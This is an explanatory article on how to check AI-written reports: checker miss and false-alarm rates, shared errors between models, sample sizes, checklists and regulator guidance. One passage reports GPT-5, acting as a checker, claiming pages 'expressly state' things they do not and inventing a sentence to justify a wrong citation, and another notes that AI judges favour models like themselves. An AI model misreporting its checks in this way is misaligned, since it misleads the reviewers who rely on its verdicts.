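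In a harder test, Verma (2026, *Is this Citation on Point?*) changed either the case or only the page number in real legal citations, then asked whether the text at the new location supported the claim. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026, *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*) planted errors in a long report on 25 varied topics. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) covers numbers in papers written by AI research agents.

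| Test | Checker | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered claims about decisions (Demir and Canbaz) | Gemini 3 Flash | 3.5% | Under 1% |
| The same claims | Llama 3.3 70B | 19% | 11% |
| Wrong case, court opinions (Verma) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3% | 11% |
| Wrong page, court opinions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44% | 11% |
| Wrong page, court opinions | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 4% |
| Wrong page, legal briefs | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17% | 12% |
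| Planted errors in a report (Leung and colleagues) | Eight models | 0–14%, depending on the error | 18–47% |
| Numbers in AI-written papers (*Beyond fabrication*) | An LLM | 36% | 5% |

The miss rate depends heavily on how subtle the errors are. A citation to the wrong page of the right case is harder to catch than a citation to the wrong case, because the wrong page often discusses the same dispute, while the wrong case is usually about a different subject. Missing support is also harder to spot than contradiction. In Demir and Canbaz's test, the models passed 15% of claims that the decision didn't mention and 4% of those it contradicted.

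The 3.5% figure may make the checking look more accurate than it is, because Gemini 3 Flash seems to have written the test claims as well. Verma's rates may make it look less accurate than it is, because legal analysts agreed with the intended labels only 84% to 88% of the time, so some of the "wrong" pages may support the claim.

Leung and colleagues built on Onweller and colleagues' checking method and found false alarms, so some of the claims that failed the earlier fact check were probably sound. If a checker rejects a fifth of sound citations, a flawless report will score only 80%. Leung and colleagues' false-alarm rates come from only about 115 supported claims, though. They also found that price did not predict accuracy, even though the most expensive model cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest.

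A stricter checker usually misses fewer unsupported claims but raises more false alarms. On 208 human-labelled claims, Goo and colleagues found that a small model called AttrScore missed 46% of unsupported claims and raised false alarms on 10% of supported ones. GPT-4o missed only 8% but raised false alarms on 54%. Switching checkers changed the measured share of unsupported citations in the same AI-written answers from about 3% to about 18%. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, reports a similar gap between two checkers. One flagged 28.8% of 2,000 claims and the other flagged 11.0%, but only 8.7% were flagged by both. A tool's count of unsupported claims is hard to interpret without knowing its error rates.

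Better instructions can help models catch more wrong pages, but they increase false alarms more for some models than for others. Verma told the models to look for quoted words on the cited page and not to accept a page merely because it was on the right topic. For court opinions, Gemini 2.5 Flash then missed 22% of wrong pages, down from 41%, but its false-alarm rate tripled to 36%. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 49%, down from 64%, and its false-alarm rate rose by only one percentage point.

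A team can also choose the miss rate it will tolerate and set the checker's threshold to match. In Goo and colleagues' method, the checker scores how likely each cited source is to support its claim. The team collects citations that people have judged unsupported and sets the threshold so that the checker would have caught, say, 90% of them. With 99 such citations, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score, and the checker flags anything at or below it. It should catch at least 90% of new unsupported citations on average, provided they resemble the old ones.

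Goo and colleagues first set the threshold using unrelated passages from the right paper, which are easy to reject. The same threshold caught only 37% of the harder unsupported claims that people had labelled in another dataset. A team that wants to use this method should therefore collect errors from its own drafts to set the threshold.

The models named in these tests are older than GPT-6 Astra, and current models may miss fewer errors. But newer models were not always better in Verma's test, where GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning caught fewer wrong pages than GPT-5.

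### What "no problems found" is worth

The value of a clean verdict also depends on the draft. Suppose a checker misses 20% of bad claims and raises false alarms on 10% of good ones. This is what happens when it checks 1,000 claims:

| Bad claims in the draft | Claims that pass | Bad claims among them | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (2%) | 886 | 4 (0.5%) | 14% |
| 100 (10%) | 830 | 20 (2.4%) | 47% |
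| 400 (40%) | 620 | 80 (13%) | 84% |

If 2% of a draft's claims are bad, a reviewer can put a fair amount of trust in those that pass, but most of the flags will be wrong. If 40% are bad, most of the same checker's flags are right, but about one in eight of the claims that pass is still bad, because there were more bad claims to miss. The same arithmetic applies to fabricated references. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), when 2% of references are fake, only about 16% of the flags from the best independent checker it covers are right.

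A clean report should also make a reviewer a little suspicious. If this checker's errors are independent, it will flag at least one claim in about 98% of sound drafts with 40 claims, so "no problems found" may mean that the program failed to open the sources.

### Does the checker share the writer's errors?

The main objection to using one AI to check another is that both may make the same mistakes. If two models learned the same popular misconception from their training data, one may write it and the other may approve it.

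Models share many errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. When one model marked the others' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that AI judges favour models similar to themselves.

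Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested something closer to support checking. Nine models from seven companies read pairs of short texts and decided whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people, then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

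Here *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, *φ* is 0 and nine models count as nine votes. Kohli found a correlation of 0.391, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent models would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so a "wrong" answer sometimes matched the view of a large minority. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only about 2.7 votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges that compared pairs of answers were worth about 3.5 votes.

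### Does having the source help?

The usual reply is that checking is easier than writing, because the writer may have relied on memory or combined twenty pages, while the checker only has to compare one claim with one source. Good evidence supports this. Zyskind's models rejected most of their own wrong claims about earlier papers when they checked each paper separately. In the research systems that Hirsch and colleagues examined, the components that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sentences, compared with 17% to 93% for the other components, most of which combined material from several places.

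But giving checkers the source doesn't make their errors independent, since Kohli's models had both texts and their errors were still related. Models can also fill gaps in a source from memory. Demir and Canbaz describe a decision that upheld a conviction under section 600(2)(a) of New York's traffic law without describing the offence. Models often accepted a claim that the case involved "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The section does cover that offence, so the mistake is harmless here, but filling gaps this way could also lead a checker to approve a popular misconception that the source never mentions.

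Using several different models helps, but voting is a poor way to combine them. Demir and Canbaz found that all seven models they tested were wrong on only 8 of 3,396 claims, and they suggest that a majority vote could substantially reduce errors. Their own figures make this doubtful, because at least four of the models were wrong on 158 claims (4.7%), and a simple majority would have been wrong or undecided on those. Gemini 3 Flash alone was wrong on about 3%. Similarly, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote still did worse than the best single model.

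Disagreement between checkers is more useful as a reason for a person to look. In *Beyond fabrication*, 51 of the 52 claims that both an LLM and a separate checker accepted were traceable to their source. The separate checker certified only a third to a half of the traceable claims, depending on its settings, so a person would still have to review many sound claims.

Running the same model again is probably a weaker safeguard than using a different one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Repeated runs can catch errors that vary from run to run, but not a misreading the model makes every time.

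A direct test can work better than asking more models for their opinions. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026), seven models voted on whether computer programs were correct, and the majority was right 82.4% of the time. Overall accuracy rose to 85.6% when the result of running a fifth of the available tests replaced one vote in each four-to-three split. Using those tests alone raised it to 87.6%.

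Most claims in a report can't be tested by running them, but software can check whether a quotation appears on the cited page. Most of the wrong-page citations in Verma's study came with quoted words. In 92% of the cases of this kind that GPT-5 missed, the quotation did not appear anywhere on the cited page, so an ordinary text search would have caught the error.

### Do people notice when the checker is wrong?

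A checker's explanation can make its mistakes harder to spot. For about two thirds of the wrong-page citations it missed, GPT-5 claimed that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that wasn't there. In one case, the cited page was supposed to support a rule that courts must read statements in context. The page discussed competition between casinos in Atlantic City, but GPT-5 accepted the citation and invented a sentence about context to justify it.

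The experiments by Irons and colleagues and in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* suggest that persuasive explanations of this kind easily mislead people. Irons and colleagues told their model to defend every answer, which a real checker wouldn't be told to do. But Verma's models were free to reject a citation, and GPT-5 still invented support for bad ones. A reviewer should therefore read the passage and reach a judgment before looking at the checker's explanation. The experiments didn't test that order, but it prevents the explanation from shaping the first reading.

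### Which verdicts need a person?

Software can confirm without supervision that quoted words appear in the source. If it doesn't find them, a person should check the source, because a scanning error or a missing hyphen can prevent a match even when the quotation is genuine. Software can also list factual sentences that have no citation.

An AI checker is good at spotting sources that are on the wrong subject or plainly contradict the claim, so reviewers can sensibly start with its flags. But a flag alone isn't enough reason to delete a claim or accuse its author, especially if most of the draft is sound. Goo and colleagues' tool marks a doubtful citation as unverified and leaves the sentence in place for someone to review.

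A person should confirm a "supported" verdict whenever an error would matter, especially when the source is on the right topic but may leave out a detail or condition. Checkers miss the most errors in these cases. A person also has to judge whether the source is good enough for the purpose. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, treats this as a separate question that depends on factors such as the study's design, date and population. For example, a small trial in healthy students may fully support a sentence about a drug but still be a poor basis for treating elderly patients.

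A support checker can't find omissions. An AI could help with the reverse check by listing each source's main points, but someone who knows the document's purpose still has to decide which points it can leave out.

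## What should a checklist for AI drafts contain, and how much should be checked?

An AI checker can flag a doubtful citation in seconds, but before the review starts, the team should decide who will open the sources, which claims they will check, and what happens if a claim fails. Choosing the checks is fairly easy, but deciding how many claims to check takes some arithmetic.

### Which check catches which failure

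"Partly" means that the check catches the error only in some cases.

| Failure | Re-adding figures | Completeness | Existence | Exact quotation | Support | Unsourced claims | Reverse check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total that doesn't add up | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Figure copied wrongly from a source | Partly | – | – | – | Yes | – | Partly |
| Missing section | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | Partly |
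| Fabricated citation | – | – | Yes | Partly | Yes | – | – |
| Corrupted citation | – | – | Yes | – | Partly | – | – |
| Altered or invented quotation | – | – | – | Yes | Partly | – | – |
| Misstated source | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | Partly |
| Unsourced claim | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Omission from a section that looks complete | – | – | – | – | Partly | – | Yes |
| Conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

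In many inherited checklists, much of the work is re-adding figures and looking for missing sections, but these checks reliably catch only two of these ten failures. The support check catches the most. In principle it makes the existence check redundant, because nobody can read a passage in a book that doesn't exist. But support checks are slow, so a reviewer will probably do them for only some of the claims, while existence checks are quick enough to run on every citation.

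None of the seven checks catches the last failure. Someone who knows the subject has to read the argument and ask whether the conclusion follows.

### One paragraph, two checklists

Here is an invented paragraph from a hospital trust's report on its patient leaflets:

> The trust's three hospitals published 412 leaflets last year: 168 at Northfield, 131 at St Anne's and 103 at the Royal. Their references need closer checking, because Baethge and Jergas (2025) found that 16.9% of citations in medical publications are fabricated. Staff already spend an average of six hours on each leaflet. In a trial at twelve hospitals, Harlow and Singh (2023) found that a reference checklist cut errors by 43%. The trust should therefore introduce one at all three sites.

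Baethge and Jergas's paper is real, but Harlow and Singh's is made up. Suppose the trust's ordinary checklist has four items:

- The totals add up.
- The required sections are present.
- Every citation has an entry in the reference list.
- The references follow the house style.

The reviewer adds the three figures, gets 402 instead of 412, and probably changes the total. The section is there and both citations have tidy entries in the reference list, so the paragraph then passes.

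With a revised list, the reviewer has to open things:

| Check | What the reviewer opens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Re-adding figures | The draft | The figures add up to 402, not 412 |
| Support, for the leaflet figures | The trust's register of leaflets | The Royal published 113, so the total was right |
| Existence | A database of medical papers, then the cited journal's archive | Baethge and Jergas's paper is there, but Harlow and Singh's isn't |
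| Unsourced claims | The draft, then an email to the writer | Nobody knows where the six hours came from |
| Support, for the 16.9% | Baethge and Jergas's paper | The figure covers claims that misrepresent their source, not fabricated citations |
| Reverse check | The same paper | The draft leaves out that only 8.0% of the claims are seriously wrong |

In the ordinary review, the reviewer noticed the mismatch but would have changed the total, which was right. So all four of the paragraph's errors would have remained: the Royal's figure, the misstated 16.9%, the unsourced six hours and the invented trial. Re-adding can show that two numbers don't match, but the reviewer needs the register to find out which one to change.

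The error in the sentence about the 16.9% is the easiest to miss, because the authors, the year and the number are all correct. But it affects what the trust should do. The 16.9% refers to citations that misrepresent real papers, so staff have to read the cited passages. Looking up each reference would be enough if those citations were fabricated.

After the revised review, the paragraph might read:

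The trust's three hospitals published 412 leaflets last year. The references in these leaflets need closer checking. Baethge and Jergas (2025) estimate that 16.9% of referenced claims in medical publications misrepresent the source, about half of them seriously. The trust should try a reference checklist at one hospital and count the errors found.

The recommendation is weaker because the invented trial was the only evidence that a checklist would work.

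### How much can a sample find?

Those five sentences took a lot of checking, and a long report may have hundreds of cited claims. The obvious shortcut is to check a random sample.

Suppose a report has 200 cited claims, 10 of them unsupported, and a reviewer checks 20 at random. The chance that the first claim is sound is 190/200. If it is, the chance that the second is also sound is 189/199, and so on. The chance that the sample misses all ten bad claims is therefore:

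190/200 × 189/199 × … × 171/181 ≈ 0.34

If 10 of a draft's 200 claims are wrong, a reviewer who checks a random 20 has about a one in three chance of finding no errors. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reviewer needs to check 51. If the only error is one false citation, a sample of 20 has a 10% chance of including it, and the reviewer would have to check 190 claims to reach 95%.

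*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI-written reviews at the AAAI-26 conference. The organisers ran all 1,356 citations from 100 of the reviews through GPTZero's checker, which marked eight as "unsure" and two as "fake". People then checked those ten by hand, and only one still appeared to be fake. Checking a random sample of 20 citations instead would have taken twice as many lookups and had about a 1.5% chance of including that one. However, nobody reported checking the 1,346 citations that the tool passed.

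A clean sample also can't rule out a mediocre draft, though it makes a very bad one unlikely. If 26 of the 200 claims were unsupported, a sample of 20 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time.

*More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI-generated documents and points out that if a reviewer can check only a fixed number of claims, a clean result means less as the document grows. For example, a random sample of 20 claims misses both bad claims about 24% of the time in a 40-claim draft, but about 81% of the time in a 200-claim draft. LLMs make it easy to produce longer drafts, so a team that always checks 20 claims may be getting less assurance than it used to.

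All of this assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad claim in the sample. The next table shows the chance of finding nothing wrong if the reviewer overlooks some of them, again with 10 bad claims among 200:

| Share of bad claims the reviewer overlooks | Sample of 20 | Sample of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 5% |
| A quarter | 45% | 12% |
| Half | 60% | 25% |
| Three quarters | 78% | 52% |

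A reviewer could realistically miss a quarter of the bad claims they check. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people with the full article in front of them missed about that share of the wrong answers. A reviewer who misses a quarter would need to check about 68 claims, instead of 51, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad claim.

Some reviewers may do much worse. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, mentions a preprint from an AI vendor in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was always right, the clinicians missed about three quarters of the faulty notes. But some of its flags may have been false alarms, and the vendor had an interest in the result.

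Checking every claim doesn't solve this problem either. A reviewer who checks all 200 but misses a quarter of the bad ones will still leave two or three of the ten bad claims in the report, on average.

A reviewer can sample the cited claims in a finished draft because they form a fixed list. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's court rules on AI, argues that statistical methods don't apply to a generated document because it is a single piece of writing, not a sample of anything. This is a good reason not to assume that the next draft will be as accurate as the last one, but it doesn't rule out sampling claims within a draft. The argument is stronger for omissions, because there is no list of missing facts to sample from. Williams thinks the only way to find them is to redo the work.

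### How much should a team check?

Random sampling can reveal that a draft has many errors, but it is likely to miss a rare one. Even when a sample of 20 claims includes at least one of the ten bad claims, it includes only about 1.5 of them on average. So a team should run quick checks on every claim, read the sources for the claims that matter most, and judge the rest from a random sample.

| Check | How much of the draft | Who does it |
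|---|---|---|
| Re-adding figures | Every total and repeated figure | Software, then a person for mismatches |
| Completeness | Every required section | A person |
| Existence | Every citation | Software, then a person for every flag |
| Exact quotation | Every quotation | Software, then a person to read the context |
| Unsourced claims | Every sentence | The writer, before the review |
| Support | Every claim the decision rests on, and a random sample of the rest | A person who didn't write the draft |
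| Reverse check | The main sources | A person who knows what the document is for |

To find the claims a decision rests on, the reviewer can ask of each recommendation which claims would change it if they were false. In the leaflet paragraph, those would include the 16.9% figure and the trial. The reviewer should mark these claims before any checking starts, so that nobody is tempted to demote one that turns out to be hard to verify.

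The reviewer should number the remaining claims and use a random number generator to choose which ones to check. Reviewers who choose for themselves will probably pick the claims that look difficult, but LLMs also get easy things wrong. Checking one whole section isn't a good substitute, because errors may cluster in another.

A sample of 20 claims is enough to expose a very bad draft. If 40 of a draft's 200 claims are unsupported, the sample will miss all 40 less than 1% of the time. A team that wants to detect a 5% error rate should check at least 51 claims.

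The team also needs to agree in advance on what a failure triggers. These rules would be reasonable:

- If a citation is fabricated, the writer takes the draft back and supplies the page or paragraph behind every cited claim. Nobody can have read a work that doesn't exist, so the other sources may be unread too.
- If a claim the decision rests on fails, the writer corrects it and reconsiders the recommendation, and the reviewer reads every other passage cited from that source.
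- If a claim in the random sample is seriously wrong, the reviewer checks all the remaining claims, or the writer cuts the ones that aren't worth checking.
- If a claim in the sample has only a minor error, the writer corrects it and the reviewer extends the sample from 20 to 51.

The third rule is strict because one failure in a sample of 20 suggests an error rate of about 5%, which would mean roughly nine more bad claims among the other 180. Correcting only the failed claim would leave those in the report. The lawyers in the Nevada brothel case made a similar mistake when they filed a corrected motion that still contained AI hallucinations.

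If 10 of the 200 claims were bad, a reviewer who overlooked nothing would find at least one in the sample about two thirds of the time. If only one were bad, the reviewer would find it just 10% of the time, so good drafts would rarely need the full check.

Software should do the first checks where it is predictable and takes little effort to run. *Beyond fabrication* recommends this order for checking numbers in AI-written papers: a rule-based checker certifies what it can, an LLM sorts the remainder, and people review what is left. The order matters because the LLM was less reliable on the harder cases. It was right about 80% of the claims it labeled traceable among those the rule-based checker had not certified.

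For now, people rather than automated tools should check whether sources support a draft's important claims. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested automated checkers on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors. The best scored 68.8% on F1, a measure that falls when a checker misses errors or raises false alarms. Misrepresented content was the hardest kind of error for every system to detect.

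Some documents need a full check, not just a sample. A lawyer should read every case cited in a court filing, because one false citation can bring a sanction. GAO has someone check every sentence of its reports, which makes sense for reports to Congress but would be excessive for an internal briefing.

### What does published guidance recommend?

The most detailed official guidance comes from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK. FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) is for the teams in audit firms that develop AI tools and the methods for using them. The regulator described it as the first from any audit regulator in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026). It divides deficient LLM output into five types:

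- Hallucinations are information that the LLM has fabricated, which would include fabricated citations and invented quotations.
- Omissions are missing information that the output should include.
- Distortions misrepresent the "meaning, emphasis or implications" of information, as a misstated source does.
- Faulty reasoning means unsupported or illogical arguments and conclusions.
- Inconsistencies are contradictions within the output, or unexplained contradictions with earlier outputs.

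An ordinary checklist mainly covers the last type. Adding faulty reasoning is useful because a reviewer busy checking footnotes can easily forget to ask whether the argument makes sense.

In its section on human review, the FRC wants a competent reviewer to assess whether the output is complete, accurate, consistent and suitable for its intended use. This may involve "forming an independent view" and comparing the output with it. For example, a reviewer might read the source material behind an AI summary, or an auditor might think of the audit risks independently before reading an AI-written list of them, both of which are close to a reverse check.

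Two worked examples show how the amount of review depends on what the output is for. In the first, an imaginary firm uses an LLM to summarise a company's board minutes. The summary helps the auditor focus on the important parts, but the auditor must still "corroborate its completeness and accuracy by reading the board minutes themselves". The firm considers dropping that requirement but decides that current models may not be consistent enough.

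In the FRC's second hypothetical example, a tool reads a company's contracts and selects the riskier ones. The auditor considers whether the selection fits what they know about the company, then tests the selected contracts in detail. Nobody reviews the tool's verdict on each contract, because the firm relies on having tested the tool thoroughly beforehand. This is sensible when the output only decides what people examine next, but it would be a poor model for a report that goes straight to a client.

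The guidance leaves the extent of review to professional judgement. It doesn't specify a sample size or how many failures should stop a document. A regulator covering many different tools can hardly set the same numbers for all of them, but an audit team still has to choose its own.

(The FRC also publishes a web version, with a warning that an AI tool converted it from the PDF and that no human has verified the result. The PDF is the official version.)

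Some guides for researchers do give numbers. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) includes a checklist close to the scheme above. The reviewer checks the source of every major empirical claim, checks every quotation, and compares a random 10–15% of citations with the cited papers. If accuracy falls below 90%, the reviewer shouldn't trust the literature review without a thorough check.

The 90% trigger is too lenient. In a sample of 20 claims, accuracy drops below 90% only if at least three fail. A draft with 10 unsupported claims in 200 would avoid the trigger about 93% of the time, and even one with 40 would avoid it about 19% of the time. The separate check on major claims would catch some of these errors, but a single serious failure should prompt more checking.

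MIDAS's *Checking AI Output*, a chapter in a guide to using AI in research, recommends verifying the 20–30% of citations that anchor the main argument and spot-checking the rest. Choosing citations by importance is a good idea, but the claim that reading abstracts is usually enough to catch slightly distorted summaries is less convincing, since a draft can match an abstract and still overstate the paper. The chapter also suggests auditing five citations to roughly estimate how much verification a workflow needs. If one citation in five were bad, a random sample of five would include no bad ones about a third of the time.

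AMWA Mid-America, a regional chapter of the American Medical Writers Association, has a list that describes what each type of AI failure looks like and what to check. One entry covers invented subgroups. A draft might report a benefit for postmenopausal patients whose cancer had spread only to the bone, when the trial included no analysis of that group. The writer has to confirm that the source reports the subgroup by name. This entry is much more useful than "check for hallucinations", because the writer knows what to look for and where.

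Official rules in law and medicine are often vaguer. New York's model court rule requires anyone using AI in a filing to review it carefully and make sure it contains no fabricated material. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 lets lawyers check less when earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on a tool. But Williams points out that nobody has published the task-by-task error rates a lawyer would need to make that judgement. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though the firm already had a written policy requiring independent verification.

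In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 official documents relevant to AI scribes, which write up medical consultations, and found the same gap in medicine. In the 13 documents specifically about scribes, the main safeguard is checking by the clinician, but few of them indicate how long this should take. The professional standards Atiku examined also don't specify whether clinicians should compare the note with the recording, the transcript or their own memory. A clinician could satisfy such a rule by glancing at the note and signing it.

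### Does checking cost more than AI saves?

Yuvaraj (2025), a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that the net value of AI to lawyers is often negligible, because the more they use it to save time, the more they have to verify by hand. Yuvaraj says they need to check because AI is not grounded in reality, its workings are opaque, and lawyers have a duty not to mislead the court.

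Yuvaraj (2025), in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, calls this a hypothesis. Testing it requires data on how long lawyers take with and without AI. The lack of such data is one of the main complaints in *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique on the Canadian legal website Slaw. The critique also argues that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and expert reports, so checking AI output isn't a new burden. Even a mediocre first draft could save time, because the lawyer can go straight to refining it.

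A reader with more than thirty years in practice replied in a comment on the article that invented cases do add work. A lawyer using ordinary research methods finds real cases and reads them, but someone checking an AI draft may spend a long time confirming that a case doesn't exist.

Both sides have a point, and which one is right in a given case probably depends on what the writer would have done without AI. Someone who writes a report without AI has to read the sources. If an AI drafts the report, part of the time saved is reading that nobody has done yet, and a support check requires someone to do it. AI will save less time on a legal argument, where most of the work is reading cases, than on a letter whose facts the lawyer already knows.

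The number of claims a team checks can determine whether AI saves it any time. Suppose AI saves 12 hours of drafting on a report with 200 cited claims, and checking whether a source supports a claim takes five minutes. Checking every claim would take nearly 17 hours, so the team would lose almost five. Checking 40 important claims and a random 20 of the others would take five hours, so the team would save seven, minus the time for the other checks. The five minutes is a guess, and a difficult court decision could take much longer. A failure in the sample could also trigger the full check and eliminate the saving, though a draft with that many errors would not have saved much time anyway.

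The team could also cut claims. Removing 50 that the report doesn't need would save about four hours of full checking.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) compares the time a check takes with the expected time lost by not checking. In one experiment, an AI reviewer checked AI-written company briefs that sometimes contained planted errors. A full check took 27 minutes. At a 5% error rate, the expected loss from checking nothing was 30 minutes, so the two options were nearly equal. If that loss is proportional to the error rate, it would be only about 12 minutes at 2%, and a full check wouldn't be worthwhile.

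The experiment also suggests that a few well-chosen checks can do better than random ones. With a single lookup, the AI reviewer caught about a third of the planted errors, roughly twice as many as it would have caught by choosing at random. With nine lookups, it caught them all. But the reviewer was a model and each brief had few places to look, so the numbers won't carry over to a person checking a long report.

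To use this method, a team needs to know its own error rate and how much damage an error would do. The random sample gives a rough estimate of the error rate. The damage can be far greater than a few minutes of rework. Deloitte, for example, gave back part of its fee because of errors.

The paradox is therefore a good argument against using AI for some tasks, but not against checking. If proper checking takes more work than the AI saves, the team should write that document without AI or use AI for a smaller part of it. Williams lists both as options for lawyers, along with partial verification, but does not list relying on output that no one has checked or reviewed.

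### Has anyone tested a revised checklist?

No published trial seems to have given reviewers either an ordinary checklist or one revised for AI drafts and compared how many errors they caught. The case for the revised list rests on studies of its separate parts and on the need to open a source to find out whether a draft misstates it.

The closest study is *Teaching the Atomic Sentence Method for Source-Verified, AI-Assisted Literature Synthesis* (2026), which describes a two-day workshop for 18 health professionals in Taiwan. Participants learned to break each source into statements of at most 25 words and label each one with its author, year and page. They could take citations from only one AI tool, which worked from papers they had uploaded. They then compared the statements with the original papers and discarded any that failed this check.

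All 18 clinicians finished the two-day workshop on source checking and would recommend it, and their median satisfaction score was 10 out of 10. This is encouraging, but the study doesn't show whether the method works. It had no comparison group, and the researchers didn't measure whether citations became more accurate or record how many statements participants discarded.

Training alone may not be enough. NEJM Clinician summarises a randomised trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors did significantly worse at diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct ones. The course may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison, but it didn't fully protect the physicians from bad suggestions. The trial also tested diagnosis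 rather than the review of drafts.

A team could test its checklist on an old report whose sources it has already verified. It could plant ten errors of different kinds in the report, then give half its reviewers the old list and half the new one. Counting the errors caught, the false alarms and the minutes spent would show whether the new list is worth the extra time. It would also show what share of errors reviewers overlook, which the team needs to know to choose a sample size.
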